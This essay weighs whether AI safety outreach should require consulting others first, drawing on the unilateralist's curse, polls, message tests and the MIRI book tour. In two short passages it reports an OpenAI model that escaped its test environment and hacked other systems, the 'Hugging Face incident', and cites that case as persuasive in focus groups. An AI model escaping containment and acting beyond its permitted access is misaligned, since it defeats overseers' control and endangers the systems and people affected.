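*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* is by a maths teacher and founding director of PauseAI Australia who began contacting politicians in early 2025 with no connections, and found that speaking to them individually worked. The teacher accepts that 50 people close to politicians would do it far better, but they did not seem to be doing it. 80,000 Hours also says it is bad when qualified people spot a gap and wait for somebody better. It is harder to know whether the teacher's conversations changed any policy. A critic commenting on Alfour's post made the same point about ControlAI, arguing that 35 signatures from MPs and more than 150 briefings do not prove that its approach works. Better evidence would be politicians who made the risk one of their main issues.

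The norm has not stopped groups with money from doing outreach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety advocates, after a decade of donations aimed at elite institutions, have turned to social video. An episode of the science series SciShow sponsored by ControlAI drew 1.8 million views. If the norm discourages anyone, it is more likely to be people without a budget, colleagues or a reputation, who are also the hardest to count.

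Some supporters of outreach also fear that it will be done badly. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* supports appeals to the general public and says PauseAI gets some things right, but argues that it is acting prematurely, in ways that risk being "massively net negative". In 2026, after an attack that AI safety groups condemned and some opponents of AI celebrated, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that such violence may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition. That is a reason to think ahead, but the article also criticises the movement for being insular, and consulting only other insiders does nothing to change that.

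## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

Defenders and critics of the consultation norm disagree about how closely AI outreach resembles the projects in the unilateralist's curse model, how long the damage from a bad campaign lasts, and whether advisers judge campaigns better than the people who plan them. There is least evidence on the last question.

### How well the model fits AI outreach

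Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society often keeps the problem under control. Many cities could afford to pump sulphates into the stratosphere to cool the climate, but it is hard to imagine one doing so over the world's objections, because countries have learned to negotiate such things. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch dangerous drugs. Markets even depend on founders who back ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three.

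Armstrong was writing about building AI, though, not about campaigns to warn people about it. Outreach is closer to politics and academia, which he lists among the systems that make use of people's biases. If an advertisement is misleading, opponents answer it, journalists check it, and another group can publish a better one. These responses help little if the advertisement reveals dangerous information or provokes violence. His reply therefore seems to support strict consultation for the few projects that carry such risks and a looser standard for ordinary persuasion.

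Several of the model's assumptions fit outreach badly, including the assumption that everyone has the same aim. Transformer quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who wants a movement built around jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a movement would end up dropping extinction risk. If McCoy asked Leicht about a campaign against data centres, Leicht's objection would partly reflect a different goal, so McCoy would have less reason to lower his own estimate of the campaign's value.

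The model also assumes that a campaign is worth the same whoever runs it. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety and funds people who make videos about it, disagrees. Its *AI safety comms work that I would be excited to see* favours helping skilled film-makers learn about AI over teaching AI safety people to make films. A campaign worth −1 if an amateur runs it might be worth +1 if a professional does. If nine amateurs have considered it and held back, the professional can learn very little from their restraint.

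Advisers' errors are also unlikely to be independent, since many of them read the same things and know each other. Suppose the errors of the five people in the model have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that at least one of them launches the campaign worth −1 falls from 58% to 41%, because five similar people are less likely to include an outlier. But if they pool their estimates, the harmful campaign goes ahead 10% of the time instead of 1%. Consultation still removes about three-quarters of the risk. Asking even a hundred similar people would only lower the 10% to 8%, so adding an adviser from outside the circle would help more than adding another from within it.

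Finally, the model treats a launch as a single irreversible act, while much outreach consists of small, repeated efforts. BlueDot gave AI safety creators more than $200,000 in six months and hoped to triple that by the end of the year. Someone who makes a confusing video can correct it in the next one. If planners notice harm a tenth of the way through a campaign and stop, they do roughly a tenth of the damage. Comments under a video may reveal that viewers misunderstood it, but some harms, such as the whole subject becoming partisan, are hard to see from inside one project.

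People can also allow for the curse, as careful bidders do, by supposing that everyone else has held back. A later analysis on LessWrong, which borrows its game theory from work on juries, covers the case where everyone does this. Suppose five people each receive a hint about whether a campaign would be good or bad. Each hint is right 75% of the time, and good and bad campaigns are equally common. If four of them would launch on any favourable hint, their silence means that all four hints were unfavourable. Even if the fifth person's hint is favourable, the chance that the campaign is good is under 4%, so a careful person holds back. But if everyone holds back for this reason, their silence doesn't show which hints they received, and a person with a favourable hint should go ahead.

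The solution is for people with favourable hints to launch only some of the time. The stable frequency is 43% with five people and about 15% with fifteen. The table shows the results.

| How five people decide | Bad campaign goes ahead | Good campaign goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own hint | 76% | 99.9% |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 86% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 90% |

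As the group grows, the 76% figure climbs towards 100% but the 43% figure hardly changes, so people who allow for the curse escape its worst result. They still make many mistakes, and the analysis itself concludes that working together reduces errors much faster. If a bad campaign would do twice as much harm as a good one would do good, the same reasoning makes people more cautious, so the bad campaign goes ahead 21% of the time and the good one only 52%.

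Campaigners may not reason this way. Firms bidding in US federal auctions have done so impressively well, but Lewis and colleagues found that people in their experiments discounted too little. Firms also get practice from bidding repeatedly, which someone who runs one advertising campaign does not.

A funder could test how well the model fits by having several reviewers score each outreach proposal before they talk to one another, recording their aims as well as their estimates, and tracking the projects that go ahead. This would show how correlated the reviewers' errors are and how much the result depends on who runs the project. Nobody seems to have published such data.

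### Whether poor outreach does lasting harm

A 2023 post on the EA Forum warned that outreach about AI risk might have succeeded too early. Its writer thought that AI capable of threatening humanity was most likely more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 the public would have seen AI's benefits and some ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. The 2023 warnings and the politicians who had taken them seriously would look silly just as the real danger approached. The writer urged campaigners to admit uncertainty about dates and to avoid antagonising researchers who work on AI's present harms, since those researchers might look right in five years.

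One commenter replied that AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would accuse the campaigners of crying wolf. Another thought that impressive AI would discredit the campaigners if it also seemed harmless.

The quiet years that the post imagined have not come. By the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. Nobody has yet seen, therefore, how the public would treat the campaigners after a long false alarm, though the warning may still have been reasonable when it was written.

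### What polls show about a backlash

Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The share has barely moved since, and it was 52% again in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. The rise came in the year after ChatGPT's release, which was also the year of the first prominent public warnings, so the figures can't separate their effects.

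Worry about human survival is also common. When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about AI ending the human race, 46% chose one of the two highest levels of concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. The two polls asked different questions, so the gap between 46% and 73% doesn't measure a change in opinion. The later poll also followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. Also that autumn, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, and Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who think so at 64%.

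These polls are evidence against a general backlash. But they measure what people think of AI, so they wouldn't show whether a campaign had raised concern about AI while damaging the reputation of the people behind it.

Polarisation is a more serious worry. In a June 2025 Pew survey of just over 5,000 people, reported by Mahoning Matters, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. A study by Clearer Thinking also found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. In an April 2026 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 51% said Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans would, a gap within the margin of error.

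On extinction, by contrast, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. The gap opened because liberals became more worried. If outreach had driven conservatives away, one would expect their concern to fall. Outreach may have failed to persuade them, and the poll can't show how much, if any, of the change among liberals came from outreach.

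### What message tests show

In the largest recent test of messages, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), 1,063 Americans saw sets of four messages drawn from a pool of 18 and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, though they were fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. This method compares messages with each other, so the one that finishes last could still persuade people. It also doesn't measure whether anyone went on to sign a petition or call a representative.

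Noah Wilson's pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, suggests that a short text on AI risk rarely puts readers off straight away, but it did not measure what they believed a month later. Wilson gave one of four texts to 100 Americans, of whom 80 were paid recruits from the survey site Prolific and 20 were his friends and family. They spent about three minutes on the whole survey, including the reading, and 79% said they were more concerned afterwards. This is weak evidence that persuasion is easy, because the study had no control group and Wilson asked people only once, immediately after the text, whether it had changed their minds. Three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned", and only one was "less concerned". The differences between the four texts were not statistically significant.

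The research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026, in which people used dials to react to scripts. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a first script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script described the Hugging Face incident instead, and catastrophic risk then seemed plausible to people who had taken it for scaremongering. The firm had not foreseen that it would need a real example. The size of the effect is uncertain because the firm changed other parts of the script at the same time and does not say how many people took part.

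Most of those people had never heard of the incident. This weakens the argument, made by AISafety.info among others, that first impressions matter less now that AI risk is widely known. People may know that someone is worried about AI but not have encountered the main arguments or events, so they have yet to form a first impression of them.

### A book that set out to alarm people

The clearest large example of recent outreach is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI had long treated persuading the public as a distraction, so the book and its tour were a sharp change of approach. It is unclear whom Yudkowsky and Soares consulted beforehand.

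Trippenbach and colleagues argued that a message as stark as the title would catch people's attention but then trigger their defences against thinking about death, so most would dismiss it. Leicht worried about popular campaigning in general. He thinks AI safety's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both.

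Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured the reaction at one stop on the tour, a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026. They compared answers given before and after the event by 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

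The survey is weak evidence about the general public because these listeners had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and one of the study's two authors had co-written the book and given the talk. Within this audience, though, the title did not produce the rejection that Trippenbach and colleagues predicted, and newcomers' views changed the most. That fits the idea that early impressions are the easiest to shape, for better or worse.

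Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026. A protest in San Francisco the next month, where Soares spoke, drew at most a couple of hundred people. In April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction risk from AI. Transformer connects the attack to the wider body of writing on AI doom, not to the book tour. Cautious advisers worry about rare, severe outcomes like this attack, and polls and audience surveys can't show whether outreach made it more likely.

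A smaller case suggests that organisations can sometimes limit the damage. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips spread of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. Reviewing his podcast before hiring him might have prevented the episode. It is unknown whether the organisation lost any influence as a result.

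A good test of lasting harm would randomly choose which towns see a campaign, then survey people in all the towns soon afterwards and again six months later. The survey would cover views of AI safety groups as well as of AI. Detecting a change of five percentage points from a starting level of 50% takes about 1,600 people in each group, and more when whole towns are randomised. A national campaign could afford this, but it would be expensive for a video. The survey would still miss effects on the few officials and journalists whose opinions matter most.

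### Whether advisers judge better than founders

No public record seems to compare advice on outreach projects with what happened afterwards. CEA's community health team has described some of its cases, but the descriptions don't show how often its warnings came true or how often projects it encouraged went badly.

In its answers to common questions, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) says that the team tries to find better experts for the areas it takes on, but often can't. The team then goes ahead if it expects that to be better than leaving the work undone. Communications was one such area until CEA hired a specialist. This is a sensible way to fill a gap, but it sets a low standard for expertise. A founder with years of experience in advertising may well have known more about it than the people giving the advice.

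The collapse of FTX led some people to doubt the team's judgment of risk as well. When the Centre for Effective Altruism announced the team's broader name in a 2023 post, a commenter complained that EA had just failed to prevent major catastrophes. The commenter objected that the team most closely associated with managing risk was broadening its work when EA needed a group that worked only on the largest dangers. A staff member replied that nearly everything on the team's list was there because it might be a source of those dangers. Another agreed that EA should probably have more capacity for managing risk.

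The criticism has some merit, since a team that looks for serious risks to a community should worry about having missed the largest one. But spotting fraud at a donor's company is a different skill from predicting how viewers will react to an advertisement, so missing the fraud at FTX is weak evidence about the team's advice on outreach. The team's 2023 review of its response to reports of misconduct is more relevant. During that review, the team wrote up anonymised versions of past cases and asked outsiders what they thought, and it could do the same with its advice on projects.

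People disagree about how much harm even well-known failures did. Intentional Insights, which promoted rational thinking and effective giving to a wide audience, is probably the most cited example of harmful outreach within EA. In an online discussion, one person argued that the community had recognised the problem and handled it well, with almost no damage done. Another replied that the loss was large, because documenting the concerns had probably taken several weeks of senior people's time. They could both be right, since losing staff time matters but is much less serious than lasting damage to a whole field. Neither offered a measure of the group's effect on public opinion.

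The same discussion helps explain why better evidence is scarce. One participant could think of perhaps ten projects with large downside risks but declined to list them because naming them might cause controversy. Another preferred not to criticise well-meaning projects in public. Their discretion is considerate, but it means newcomers have to take the danger on trust and critics cannot check it.

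Laboratory evidence only partly supports consulting a group. *Same Process, Different Outcomes* reports an experiment in which people bid for a company whose value they didn't know, a task in which it is easy to overpay. When group members disagreed, they usually adopted the middle proposal rather than the best one. As a result, groups did better than individuals on a simple version of the task but worse on a harder one. Adopting the middle proposal protects a group from one member's extreme judgment, which is the problem behind the unilateralist's curse, but not from a mistake that most members share. A new kind of campaign on a disputed subject is probably closer to the harder task.

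Professional message testers also guessed wrong about what would persuade conservatives, and found out only by trying a different script. A small test is likely to be better evidence of how an audience will react than the founder's or the adviser's opinion. The case for consulting advisers is stronger on matters that a test can't reveal, such as a confidential negotiation or a similar project that failed quietly.

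The largest gap in the evidence is good projects that nobody started. A harmful campaign may get press coverage, but researchers have no record of a good one that its planner dropped after two discouraging calls. An advisory team could begin to fill this gap by estimating the likelihood of serious harm for every project it hears about, asking the planner to do the same, and recording both estimates. A year later, it would contact every planner, including those who had given up. When advisers were evenly divided on a set of projects, a funder could choose among them by lottery, so that the rejected projects formed a fair comparison with the funded ones.

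Distinguishing advisers who are right 75% of the time from founders who are right 60% of the time would take about 150 projects with known outcomes. The community health team described 19 cases from about a year of its work. At that rate, collecting 150 would take roughly eight years, even if every case concerned a project. Several funders and advisers could collect them sooner by pooling their records, but those records would not cover people who were too discouraged to ask anyone.
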